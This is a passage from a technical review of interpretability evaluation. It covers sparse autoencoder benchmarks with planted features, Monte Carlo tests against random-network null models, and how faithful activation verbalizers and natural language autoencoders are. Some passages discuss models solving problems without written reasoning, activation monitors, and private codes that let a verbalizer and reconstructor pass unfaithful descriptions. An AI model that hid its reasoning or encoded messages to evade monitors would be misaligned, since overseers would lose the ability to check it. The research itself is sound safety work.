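| A few common features, many rare | TopK | about 71% | 43% |
| | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | about 71% | 7–9% |

When all 3,200 features were equally common, BatchTopK recovered only 3 of them with a cosine similarity above 0.8. When frequencies varied, as they do in practice, the SAEs recovered almost only the most common features.

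A rough calculation shows how an SAE can explain so much variance without finding the features. Suppose its decoder directions are completely random. In 100 dimensions, their cosine similarities with a given activation vector are spread around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the SAE activates the 20 best-aligned of its 3,200 latents, their average similarity is about 0.28. Added together, the 20 directions contribute 20 × 0.28 = 5.6 along the activation vector. The rest of each direction has a squared length of about 0.92 and points somewhere unrelated, so these parts largely cancel. After rescaling, the share of variance explained is:

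5.6² / (5.6² + 20 × 0.92) ≈ 0.63

Random directions could therefore explain about 63% of the variance, close to the 67% that the three unsuccessful designs achieved, so reconstruction is almost useless as evidence of feature recovery here. For the Gemma SAEs discussed earlier, the same calculation gives 41%. The Frozen Decoder with evenly drawn directions explained 43% of the variance in that case, and full training explained 85%. Reconstruction is more informative there, although it still cannot show that the directions are right.

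TopK's near-perfect result shows that the features could be found, so the other designs' failure was not due to an impossible task. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK does better because it allows exactly 20 active latents for every input, which leaves less room for alternative solutions.

Unlike these features, real ones are not independent of one another. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) built a more realistic test with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and about two thirds belong to hierarchies, where a feature like "golden retriever" can be active only if "dog" is, and never at the same time as another breed. The SAEs have only 4,096 latents, because a real network probably has more features than any SAE has latents.

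The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1-score of about 0.88 for detecting when its features were active. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers averaged 0.97, so the activations contained information that the SAEs did not extract. Another design, Matching Pursuit, reconstructed the activations best but was poor at recovering features. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the features overlap more, its reconstruction improved while its recovery got worse.

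The two studies disagree about which designs work, so knowing the true features is not enough to produce a stable ranking of SAE designs. Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench, and Matryoshka had the worst recovery, with an average similarity of 0.31 between true and learned features at 20 active latents. TopK had the best, at 0.64. The studies used different training settings and measures of recovery, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not test TopK.

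Planted features can also test the metrics that researchers use on real SAEs. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, built a perfect SAE from the 4,096 most common planted features, with an encoder that returns their exact activations. Any sensible metric should give this SAE the top score, but 11 of 35 trained SAEs scored higher on spurious correlation removal, one of the SAEBench tests. At its standard setting, another test, targeted probe perturbation, did not correlate with how well the trained SAEs matched the true features. It was the only SAEBench test on which a random network had outscored a trained one, and that result now looks more like a flaw in the metric. Sparse probing did much better, with correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.9.

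Chanin's method cannot test automated label scores, because its planted features are random directions with no meaning in language. An explainer would have no text to read and no correct label to find. The method can validate an SAE or a metric like sparse probing, but testing a labelling pipeline requires components that respond to text in a known way, like those in FIND.

### From planted answers to real networks

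Failure on a test with planted answers is usually easier to interpret than success. SAEs are designed on the assumption that features are directions that add together, and the artificial data in SynthSAEBench satisfies that assumption. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that an SAE design that fails on this benchmark is therefore unlikely to work on a real language model. Their argument holds only if the artificial problem is no harder than the real one in other respects. Nobody knows how many features a real network has or how strongly they overlap, so a benchmark could be too hard as well as too easy.

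Some evidence suggests that SynthSAEBench resembles real networks in relevant ways. It reproduces several known results, including that Matryoshka SAEs detect concepts well despite their weaker reconstruction, and that SAEs with more active latents tend to detect more of a feature's occurrences but also produce more false alarms. However, its designers chose which properties to include, and they warn that real networks may have others that nobody has thought to model.

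TopK did well on the 3,200 artificial features, but on real activations TopK SAEs compared with the frozen baselines much as the other designs did. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that TopK's advantage came from the simplified setup. The evidence for this is indirect, because the tests on real activations did not measure feature recovery, which nobody can yet measure there. Still, the artificial result alone is not a good reason to trust TopK's latents in a real model.

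To test transfer directly, Khan and colleagues ran their explainer agent on a circuit in Llama 3 8B that adds three numbers. Other researchers had published the circuit after the reported end of the training data for GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, so these models were unlikely to have memorised the answer, although they could still guess it from similar circuits in their training data. The circuit has ten components, some of which look important but have little causal effect. Three people rated the agent's descriptions.

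| Model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

Gemini wrote the best descriptions on the artificial circuits, by a small margin, and identified the most tasks. On the real circuit it was by far the worst, getting seven of the ten components wrong, because it often treated a component as a cause of the answer when the component's activity was only correlated with the answer. Ten components are too few for a firm ranking, and the answers used for scoring came from the researchers' own interventions, so they could contain errors. Even so, a researcher who chose an explainer by its score on the artificial circuits could have picked the one that did worst on the real circuit.

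## Statistical tests against a null model

Most controls produce two scores, one for the real system and one for a null version of it. If a trained network's labels average 0.78 and a random network's average 0.74, the researcher has to decide whether the gap could be due to chance. A statistical test assesses this by comparing the real score with the range of scores that null models produce.

### The Monte Carlo test

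*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a simple procedure. The researcher creates B null models, runs the whole method on each and records the scores. The p-value is:

p = (1 + number of null scores at least as high as the observed score) / (B + 1)

A small p-value means that null models rarely score as high as the real system. *deep-significance* (2022), a paper on significance testing for neural networks, points out that a p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

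The added 1 counts the observed score as one of the possible outcomes. If the real network were no different from the null models, its score would be equally likely to take any of the B + 1 places in the ranking. It would rank first with probability 1/(B + 1), so this is the smallest possible p-value.

| Number of null models | Smallest possible p-value |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 19 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.048 |
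| 100 | 0.0099 |
| 999 | 0.001 |

A comparison with one random network can therefore never be significant by this test, however large the gap. A very large gap, such as the one between scores of 0.85 and 0.01 for reconstructing chess positions, can still be convincing, but only if one assumes that random networks' scores don't vary that much.

The ranking argument also requires the real system to be interchangeable with the null models if the null hypothesis is true. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) states this assumption for tests that shuffle pairs of data. The assumption is less natural for random networks, because training changes the size of the weights as well as what the network represents. A small p-value shows that the trained network is unlike the random ones, but not which of these differences produced the result.

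### Three experiments with probes

The paper containing the Monte Carlo proposal also tests it on probes, using 100 random networks in each experiment. The first two experiments used BERT and randomly reinitialised copies of it. At each layer, one set of probes classified 1,000 film-review sentences as positive or negative, and another identified the part of speech of each word in 500 sentences. The third experiment predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160M's activations on their names. In its random networks, only the layers after the trained embeddings were random.

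| Task | Compared with guessing | Compared with random networks |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Parts of speech | Layers throughout the network are better | Only the middle layers are significantly better, and by a smaller margin |
| Geography | Even the embeddings alone are much better | The final layers are significantly better |

If the threshold was 0.05, at least five of the 100 random networks equalled or beat BERT on sentiment at every layer. A random network still gives "wonderful" and "awful" different vectors, which may be enough for a probe to do well. BERT's advantage tended to grow in later layers.

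The comparison measures how much part-of-speech information the trained network adds. Much of this information is already in the token embeddings and survives random layers, so the result does not mean that the other layers lack it.

For geography, the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38% by the end of the network, and trained layers did slightly better. In the final layers, the gap between them was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random networks' scores. Pythia therefore learned something about location beyond what its embeddings contain, but a comparison with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much it learned.

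### One network is one observation

An invented example shows how the test would work for labels. A team labels 100 latents from a trained network, and their average score is 0.78. The team then reinitialises the network 19 times, trains an SAE on each copy and labels 100 latents from each. The 19 averages range from 0.70 to 0.77, with a mean of 0.74. No random network reached 0.78, so:

p = (1 + 0) / (19 + 1) = 0.05

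With only 19 random networks, one unusual network can decide the result. If one had scored 0.79, the p-value would have been 0.10. With 99 random networks, one score above 0.78 would give a p-value of 0.02.

It is tempting to save effort by comparing the 100 latents from the trained network with 100 from a single random network, as if each latent were an independent test of what training adds. Suppose that individual latents' scores have a standard deviation of 0.12. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

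0.12 × √(2/100) = 0.017

If the team drew the random network that averaged 0.70, the gap would be almost five standard errors, and a t-test would give a p-value below 0.00001. With the network that averaged 0.77, the p-value would be about 0.56. The conclusion would depend on which random network the team drew, and the test result would not reveal this. Using more latents would not help, because with 10,000 from each network, even a gap of 0.01 would be almost six standard errors.

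*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) describes the same mistake with rats. If a researcher treats one rat, leaves another untreated and examines 100 cells from each, the 200 measurements come from only two animals. Any difference could come from the treatment or from ordinary variation between rats. In another example, with ten measurements from each of two rats, the p-value is 0.0000003 if all 20 measurements are treated as independent and 0.29 if only the rats are. In one issue of *Nature Neuroscience*, 12% of papers made this mistake and another 36% may have.

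Labelling more latents gives a more precise average for one network, but it does not measure how much random networks differ. The Monte Carlo test avoids this problem by reducing each network to a single score. It still includes only one trained network, so its conclusion applies only to that network. A claim about training in general would require several training runs.

### Testing many labels at once

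Claims about individual labels require a separate test for each label, and with many tests, some worthless labels are likely to pass by chance. If a researcher tests the labels of 131,072 latents at a significance threshold of 0.05 and every label is worthless, about 6,554 will pass.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Here that gives 0.05/131,072, or about 0.0000004. A p-value that small requires more than 2.6 million null scores for each label.

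The added 1 in the formula matters a great deal with so many tests. *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) gives the example of 30,000 genes, none with a real effect, and 1,000 random shuffles for each. Without the added 1, about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero and would stay significant after any correction for multiple testing.

Pooling null scores across latents reduces the number of shuffles each latent needs. *LaVCa* (2025), a system that writes captions for voxels in the human visual cortex, shuffles each voxel's activity 1,000 times and compares every real score with the pooled null scores of all voxels. With 131,072 latents, 20 shuffles per latent would produce the required 2.6 million null scores. However, pooling assumes that chance scores vary equally for all latents. A rarely active latent with few test passages has more variable chance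 scores, so pooling could make its p-value too small.

*LaVCa* also uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted results that are false. The procedure sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest k for which the kth p-value is at most 0.05 × k/N, and accepts the first k results. If it accepted 50,000 labels, one would expect at most about 2,500 to be no better than chance. That may be acceptable for a survey of a dictionary, but someone relying on a single label to monitor for deception would need stronger evidence.

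If a researcher searches thousands of latents for the best one, the null model should include the same search. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did this when they looked for latents that were more active in Qwen's philosophical answers than in practical ones such as recipes. They shuffled the answers between the two groups 200 times and each time recorded the largest difference among about 32,000 latents. If none of these 200 differences is as large as the real one, the p-value is 1/201 (just under 0.005) and needs no correction for the number of latents. Such a result supports a link between a latent and a type of answer, but doesn't show that any particular label for the latent is correct.

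Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, created an artificial counterpart, or knockoff, for every latent. The knockoffs had the same correlations with one another as the real latents, but no link to the outcome of interest, in this case the sentiment of film reviews. A classifier then received both. A latent with no link to sentiment is equally likely to get more or less weight than its knockoff, so the number of knockoffs that outweigh their latents by a wide margin estimates how many latents outweigh their knockoffs by that margin by chance. Enkhbayar selected 129 of the 512 most active latents in one layer of Pythia-70M at a target false discovery rate of 10%.

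The guarantee depends on how well the knockoffs imitate the latents. Enkhbayar drew the knockoffs from a normal distribution, which fits SAE activations poorly because the activations are never negative and often zero. A latent with a real but weak link to sentiment can miss the threshold, so the test doesn't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of latents are noise or spurious correlations.

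Burns, Thomason and Tansey (2019) treated model interpretation as a multiple-testing problem in *Interpreting Black Box Models via Hypothesis Testing*. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) still lists multiple-testing methods for screening thousands of neurons as future work.

### Significant differences and large ones

In the invented example, the trained network's labels scored 0.28 above guessing, and the average random network's scored 0.24 above it, which is 86% of the trained network's margin. If the team ran 999 random networks and none reached 0.78, the p-value would fall to 0.001, but the gap between the trained network and the random average could still be 0.04. A report should give the size of this gap as well as the p-value.

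Researchers can also decide before the analysis how large a gap must be to pass. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues for such numerical thresholds because a researcher can't quietly weaken a claim that misses one. When its data allow only a few distinct shuffles, *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) relies mainly on a preset threshold for effect size and treats the significance test as supporting evidence.

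A non-significant result does not prove that there is no difference. The sentiment experiment does not show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment, since more sentences or a more sensitive measure might have revealed an advantage. To argue that trained and random networks score the same, a team would have to choose the smallest difference that matters, say 0.02, and show that the data rule out anything larger. In the invented example, random networks varied by up to 0.07, so testing only a few of them could not rule out a difference larger than 0.02.

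### Choosing a null model

The p-value formula works with any null model, but the conclusion depends on which one the researcher uses. The costs in this table assume the researcher is labelling SAE latents, except for rotation, which suits neurons better.

| Null model | What a significant result supports | Work for each draw |
|---|---|---|
| Fully random network | Training made a difference | New activations, SAE, labels and scores |
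| Network with one random block of layers | What that block learned made a difference | New activations, SAE, labels and scores |
| Randomly rotated activations | The original neurons are easier to label than arbitrary mixtures of them | New labels and scores |
| Shuffled labels | The labels fit their own components better than other components | New scores |
| Early checkpoint | Later training made a difference | New activations, SAE, labels and scores |

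Rotating the activations is a poor test of whether an SAE found real features. An SAE trained on rotated activations can find the same features in rotated directions, so its labels should score about as well as those of the original SAE.

Early checkpoints are convenient when developers have released them, as they have for Pythia. But a training run has only one checkpoint at each step, and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical, so they cannot provide 100 independent null models. Researchers can instead draw new random weights as often as needed.

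Scoring is a small part of the cost of testing against random networks. At the price Paulo and colleagues paid for fuzzing, scoring 100 latents costs about 68 cents, so scoring 100 from each of 100 random networks would cost $68. Training the SAEs takes much more computing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* used 100 million tokens for each SAE, and at that rate 100 random networks would require 10 billion tokens for a single layer. It makes sense to shuffle the labels first and train SAEs on random networks only if the real labels score clearly higher than the shuffled ones.

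### When several labels fit

A label can outperform every null model even when other labels fit equally well. Suppose the test passages for the recipe latent contain "cups" and "teaspoon" but never "grams". The labels "units of measurement in recipes" and "kitchen measures of volume" then predict the same activity and get the same p-value. Adding passages with "grams" would help to choose between them, but comparing against more random networks would not.

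*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this problem non-identifiability and considers it more serious than chance results. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that should correctly answer a chosen set of questions about the network. If several explanations answer all the questions correctly, the data cannot show which is right, and the researcher should report all of them. Adding questions can eliminate some candidates but never adds new ones. The paper therefore describes correcting for dead-salmon results as "a low bar".

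Researchers can ask further useful questions by intervening on a network, although the answers don't always settle the matter, as the network with two pathways showed. Guo, Li and Chen (2026) proved in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that recorded activations alone generally do not determine what an intervention on a latent will do, because the intervention can move the activations in a direction that ordinary text never does.

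### How much testing is necessary

People who build AI systems can often manage without formal tests because public benchmarks expose ideas that don't work. Interpretability has no equally trusted benchmark, so errors are easier to miss. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) checked whether the evidence in interpretability research, including reports by AI research agents, was consistent with the conclusions. The most common failure was not testing for statistical significance. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rated four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None met all three standards, and sparse autoencoders (SAEs) failed on reproducibility.

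A researcher browsing latents for ideas does not need a p-value for each one, and requiring 100 random networks at that stage would discourage exploration. A formal test becomes necessary when the researcher presents an idea as a finding. The test should use new passages, because the researcher used the original ones to help select the idea.

Claims that labels are useful also need a comparison. Another objection is that if labels help an auditor find a dangerous behaviour, it may not matter whether they beat a random network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* partly supports this view, since it values explanations that help people predict and control a system. But the auditor might have found the behaviour just as quickly with shuffled labels or with none. Researchers can check this by running the same test with the auditor's success rate as the score.

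A fully random network may also be too easy to beat. In the geography experiment, Pythia could have beaten one through its embeddings alone, which is a reason to keep the trained embeddings in the null model, as the researchers did. Failing an easy test is still informative, though, and average label scores often fail to separate trained networks from fully random ones.

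## The same controls for models that put activations into words

A component's label stays the same whatever text the network processes. Some language models, called verbalizers, instead describe a network's activations at one moment, such as just after it has processed a user's question. The network whose activations a verbalizer describes is called the target.

This difference affects how researchers can test the descriptions. The label "units of measurement in recipes" predicts when a latent will be active, so researchers can score it on passages the explainer never saw. A verbalizer's description covers one activation vector from one text and predicts nothing about other passages, so researchers have to compare it with that text, with what the target does next, or with the vector itself.

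A model's written reasoning may reveal less of its thinking in future. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore considers it more urgent to develop monitors that inspect activations directly. Verbalizers could serve as such monitors, but only if their descriptions are true.

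### Two routes to a right answer

The simplest method, Patchscopes, needs no training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. It inserts the activation vector of one token from the target into the verbalizer while the verbalizer processes a prompt such as "The name of the city is". The verbalizer then completes the prompt. Another method, Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), trains the verbalizer to answer questions about activations and gives it the vectors of all the tokens at one layer.

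Suppose the target has read "United States" and a researcher asks the verbalizer which currency the country uses. The verbalizer might decode "dollar" from the activations, which would show that the target had recalled the currency. Or it might decode only "United States" and supply "dollar" from its own training. The answer is the same, but in the second case it shows only that the target had read "United States", which the researcher already knew.

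Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested which of these happens. They call information privileged if it is available from inspecting a model's internal states but not from prompting the model.

### Answering from the text alone

Their first control removes the activations. They gave the text and the question to an ordinary copy of the model and compared its answers with those of the verbalizers. The test used six kinds of fact that earlier work on verbalizers had also used. An answer counted as correct if it appeared within the first 20 tokens of output. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

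| Question | LIT | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Athlete's position | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Athlete's sport | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On average, the model that saw only the text did as well as the trained verbalizer. With another model, Ministral 8B, it did better, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.61 for LIT. Patchscopes did much worse on both, even though it was scored leniently. It produces one output for each layer where the vector can be inserted, and only one of them has to contain the answer.

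The averages for Llama were equal, but LIT was significantly better on both questions about athletes and significantly worse on foods. LIT was not given the text, so it must have got at least the subject of each question from the activations. The test does not establish whether LIT also read the target's answer from them or worked out its own.

Using different models as target and verbalizer would help separate their knowledge, but this mostly failed. When Li and colleagues trained Ministral to read Llama's activations, Ministral's accuracy on the six questions was between 0.00 and 0.20.

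### Rebuilding the text from the activations

A verbalizer can answer from its own knowledge only if the activations contain enough of the text. To check whether they do, Li and colleagues trained a model on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct the original text from Llama's activations at layer 15. They then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama, which had no access to the activations.

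With the activations of all tokens, this two-step method averaged 0.64 accuracy, the same as LIT. With the activation of a single token, its best average was about 0.3, compared with 0.38 for Patchscopes. But Patchscopes had many chances to produce the answer, and it averaged about 0.1 when limited to one layer to read from and one place to insert the vector.

The experiment shows that a verbalizer could get these scores by recovering the text and answering the question itself, but not that verbalizers do this. Testing whether they do requires facts that the target model knows and the verbalizer does not.

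### Facts that only the target knows

Li and colleagues created such facts with PersonaQA, a dataset about fictional people. Each person has a country of origin and a favourite food, drink, music genre, sport and board game. They trained the target on biographies and interviews of these people, then asked verbalizers that had not seen those texts about the target's activations.

There are three versions. In the original, a person's attributes fit the name, so someone with an Italian-sounding name might come from Italy. The shuffled version reassigns the attributes at random. In the fantasy version, the names and the attributes are both made up. This table gives the average accuracy over the six attributes:

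| Version | Text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Fantasy | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

For countries, LIT's accuracy dropped from 0.72 in the original version to 0.03 in the shuffled one. Its answers about the shuffled target also matched the original attributes better than those the target had learned. The verbalizer was evidently guessing from people's names. Without the shuffled version, 0.72 would have looked like good evidence that the verbalizer could read the target's knowledge.

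Patchscopes still scored 0.24 on sports and 0.27 on board games after the shuffle. Li and colleagues attribute this to its many outputs and the small number of popular sports and games. If there were ten possible sports, outputs that named three different ones would include the right one 30% of the time. A fair baseline would get the same number of guesses.

The zeros in the fantasy version are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the target had learned the facts, but a model can learn someone's favourite food without representing it in the activations that the verbalizer receives. A positive control would show whether those activations contained the information. In a follow-up with 200 people and at most ten possible answers per attribute, they trained a probe on the target's activations, and it averaged only 0.25. The verbalizers may therefore have failed partly because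 the activations contained little of the information.

In the follow-up, Li and colleagues also did the reverse, training a verbalizer on the fantasy facts and giving it activations from a target that had not been trained on them. A verbalizer that only reported what the target had learned would have scored zero.

| | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|
| Target and verbalizer both learned the facts | 0.35 | 0.24 |
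| Only the verbalizer learned them | 0.37 | 0.27 |

Accuracy did not fall when the target lacked the knowledge. Some of the correct answers could be lucky guesses, because a verbalizer that had learned only the lists of possible answers would be right at least 10% of the time. Whether guessed or not, these answers did not come from the target. In safety work, such a verbalizer could attribute dangerous knowledge to a model that does not have it.

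These experiments used models with 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger verbalizers would be more faithful. They also do not conclude that verbalizers are useless. For example, they suggest finding inputs to which the two models respond differently and checking whether the verbalizer changes its answer when it receives the target's activations.

### Natural language autoencoders

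A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a verbalizer trained without questions and answers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) pair the verbalizer with a reconstructor, which must rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's description. Anthropic's introduction for general readers, *natural language autoencoders*, explains that researchers cannot check a description directly because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so they count a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

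The method works as follows:

1. The verbalizer starts as a copy of the target. It receives a fixed prompt in which the activation h replaces the vector of one token, and it writes a few short paragraphs.
2. The reconstructor starts as a copy of the target's layers up to the one where h came from. It reads the description and produces an estimate ĥ.
3. Training adjusts the reconstructor to reduce the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖². It also adjusts the verbalizer, by reinforcement learning, to write descriptions that lead to smaller errors.

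The usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE), as for SAEs:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. The NLAs for three Claude models scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective does not require readable text. In early experiments, some NLAs drifted into garbled text while their reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both parts on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which they prompted to describe what a language model would be "thinking about" at a given point in a text. A penalty later keeps the verbalizer close to this style. Because the verbalizer learns the style of its explanations from another model's guesses, a plausible tone is not evidence that its explanations describe the activation correctly.

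Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the descriptions revealed information that the activations should contain, such as a user's occupation. Results improved during training, but sometimes only slightly, as on one classification test where the score of the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. They note that a language model given the full text would probably do well on all of these tests, so they use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in earlier benchmarks.

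They also found that the descriptions often contain confabulations, false details presented as fact. For example, an NLA given a text about Korean historical records named a specific source that the text did not mention. Claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about details. On average, removing a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than removing a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be a reliable test of any single claim.

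### Changing one claim at a time

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined how much the reconstruction score depends on individual claims. The audit used a publicly released NLA for layer 20 of Qwen-2.5-7B. Dingeto first measured a floor by comparing reconstructions with activations from other texts, and then rescaled the score:

score = (cos(ĥ, h) − floor) / (1 − floor)

The mismatched pairs had an average cosine similarity of −0.001, while correctly matched descriptions scored 0.84. Like shuffled labels, the mismatched pairs show that the score depends on having the right description, but not that everything in the description is right.

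For that, Dingeto had a language model change one claim at a time to a false alternative, for example by replacing one king's name with another. If the score fell by more than a set threshold, the reconstruction depended on that claim. Across 1,517 specific claims, the share that mattered was:

| Required fall in the score | Claims that mattered |
|---|---|
| 0.02 | 4.2% |
| 0.05 | 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 1.6% |

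The NLA could therefore replace nearly any specific detail with a false one and keep almost the same score. Dingeto treats these figures as lower bounds because the test can miss claims that matter. In a positive control, Dingeto used the reconstruction score to identify a topic that the activation was known to encode, and this worked only 28% of the time. If the claim test missed real dependence equally often, the 2.1% would rise to about 8%, although the two tests are too different for an exact correction.

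Repetition could be one reason for the low sensitivity. If a description gives the same fact in two places, changing it in only one place may have little effect, just as removing one component has no effect when another does the same job.

The quality of the edits also matters. One language model made valid edits only 68% of the time. It often rewrote the surrounding text too, which inflated the share of claims that seemed to matter by a factor of about seven. Dingeto used the edits from another model, 99% of which were valid.

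Other results suggest that the score mainly reflects the gist of the text:

| Change to the description | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.84 |
| Paraphrase | 0.75 |
| Hide the function words, such as "the" and "of" | 0.72 |
| Shuffle the words | 0.32 |
| Hide the content words | 0.04 |

Probes showed a similar pattern, recovering specific facts from the activations about a third as accurately as the gist. Many of the details may be missing from the activations, in which case no verbalizer could report them accurately and a faithful one would leave them out.

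Dingeto also ran a version of the text-only control by giving the reconstructor the original text instead of the description. The score was 0.27, which Dingeto interprets as evidence that the description contains much more than a restatement of the input. That interpretation seems too strong. The target computed the activation from the original text, so the text contains everything needed to compute it. The low score mostly shows that the reconstructor had learned to read descriptions and not ordinary text.

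### Private codes between verbalizer and reconstructor

The verbalizer and the reconstructor train together, so they can develop a code in which a false statement stands for something else. Dingeto looked for such codes in small transformers trained on invented stories, where the correct description of every activation is known.

In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description put her at a market with a mirror and still scored 0.94. Changing "market" to another wrong place lowered the score by 0.10, and changing "mirror" lowered it by 0.11. The reconstructor was therefore using both words, although both were wrong. It also depended on the claim that Mia goes on to paint, even though the network had not yet reached the part of the story about what she does next.

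All five NLAs trained in the standard way developed codes like this. Dingeto confirmed that the codes were private by scoring the same descriptions with an independent reconstructor that had never seen that verbalizer's output. In the parts of the stories affected by codes, the share of claims that mattered fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims continued to matter, so the drop was not just due to the independent reconstructor being less accurate.

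These experiments do not show that released NLAs contain such codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of hidden information when they paraphrased descriptions, translated them into French or reordered their points. However, those tests mainly detect codes that depend on exact wording or order. If "mirror" stands for a compass, a reconstructor that understands French might treat "miroir" the same way, and the code would survive translation. An independent reconstructor is a better test for codes based on meaning.

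Dingeto's proposed remedy changes the target instead of the verbalizer. While the target trains, small linear classifiers read chosen facts from its activations, and feedback to the target keeps those facts easy to read. In the story experiments, new NLAs then described the chosen facts almost perfectly, without codes. On Pythia-160M, a real but small model, the share of stated words that were true rose from 0.06 to 0.44.

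A separate probe was more reliable than the description. It ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.82 without the extra training. It still worked when Dingeto replaced true words with false ones chosen to keep the reconstruction score high, with an AUROC of 0.95 against 0.51. But the protection covers only words chosen in advance, and most of it disappears within a few hundred steps of further training without the classifiers.

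### Useful descriptions with false details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) measured confabulation in four released NLAs for open models. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the source text. Between 76% and 93% of the claims were unsupported or contradicted.

The same descriptions were informative. A language model that saw only the description picked the text's true continuation from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. Since a vague topic might be enough for that, Lek and colleagues added a harder test with pairs of similar texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They asked who lent the book and compared the probability of the correct answer given each description:

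log(probability with the right description / probability with the other one)

If the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2, the score is log 4, or 1.39. A description that mentions only that a book was lent would score zero. This test is the counterpart of testing a label on near misses. Scores rose from roughly 0.6–1.1 before reinforcement learning to 1.2–2.4 within a few hundred updates, so the NLAs learned to convey details that distinguish one text from another. Part of such a rise can come from the other description becoming more misleading, so Lek and colleagues report that effect separately.

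In the three NLAs they trained themselves, confabulation also increased as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate. The studies used different target models and judged claims differently, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Neither found the decline one would expect if reconstruction rewarded accuracy.

The percentages need careful interpretation because Lek and colleagues compare claims only with the source text, so some unsupported claims may be correct. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a prompt that gives Claude the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it". Claude already seems to plan "rabbit" as the rhyme before it writes the second line. A description of that plan could be true of the model and still count as unsupported, since "rabbit" is not yet in the text. Claims that contradict the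 text, such as an invented name for a person whom the text names, are still errors.

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reconstruction score itself. All the activations have length 1, and if μ is the average of the activations that fit a description, the smallest possible expected error is:

2 − 2‖μ‖

For example, suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" correctly rules out two of the four directions. But left and right average to zero, as do all four directions, so the best possible error is 2 with or without the description, and the verbalizer gets no reward for providing it.

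Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. For example, if the noisy copy lies between right and up, the description "horizontal" makes right the better guess and so earns a reward. The next table compares the methods by the share of claims that were unsupported or contradicted.

| Target model | Released NLA | Standard NLA, retrained | Flow-NLA |
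|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93% | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83% | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81% | 73% |

On average, Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as those of the standard NLAs, but most of their claims lacked support in the text. The new reward still measures how well a description predicts the activation, not whether its claims are true.

### Identifying an activation without explaining it

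Researchers can check claims about the text by reading it. Claims about what the model believes or intends are harder to check and usually matter more for safety. Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that reconstruction cannot support these claims about beliefs and intentions.

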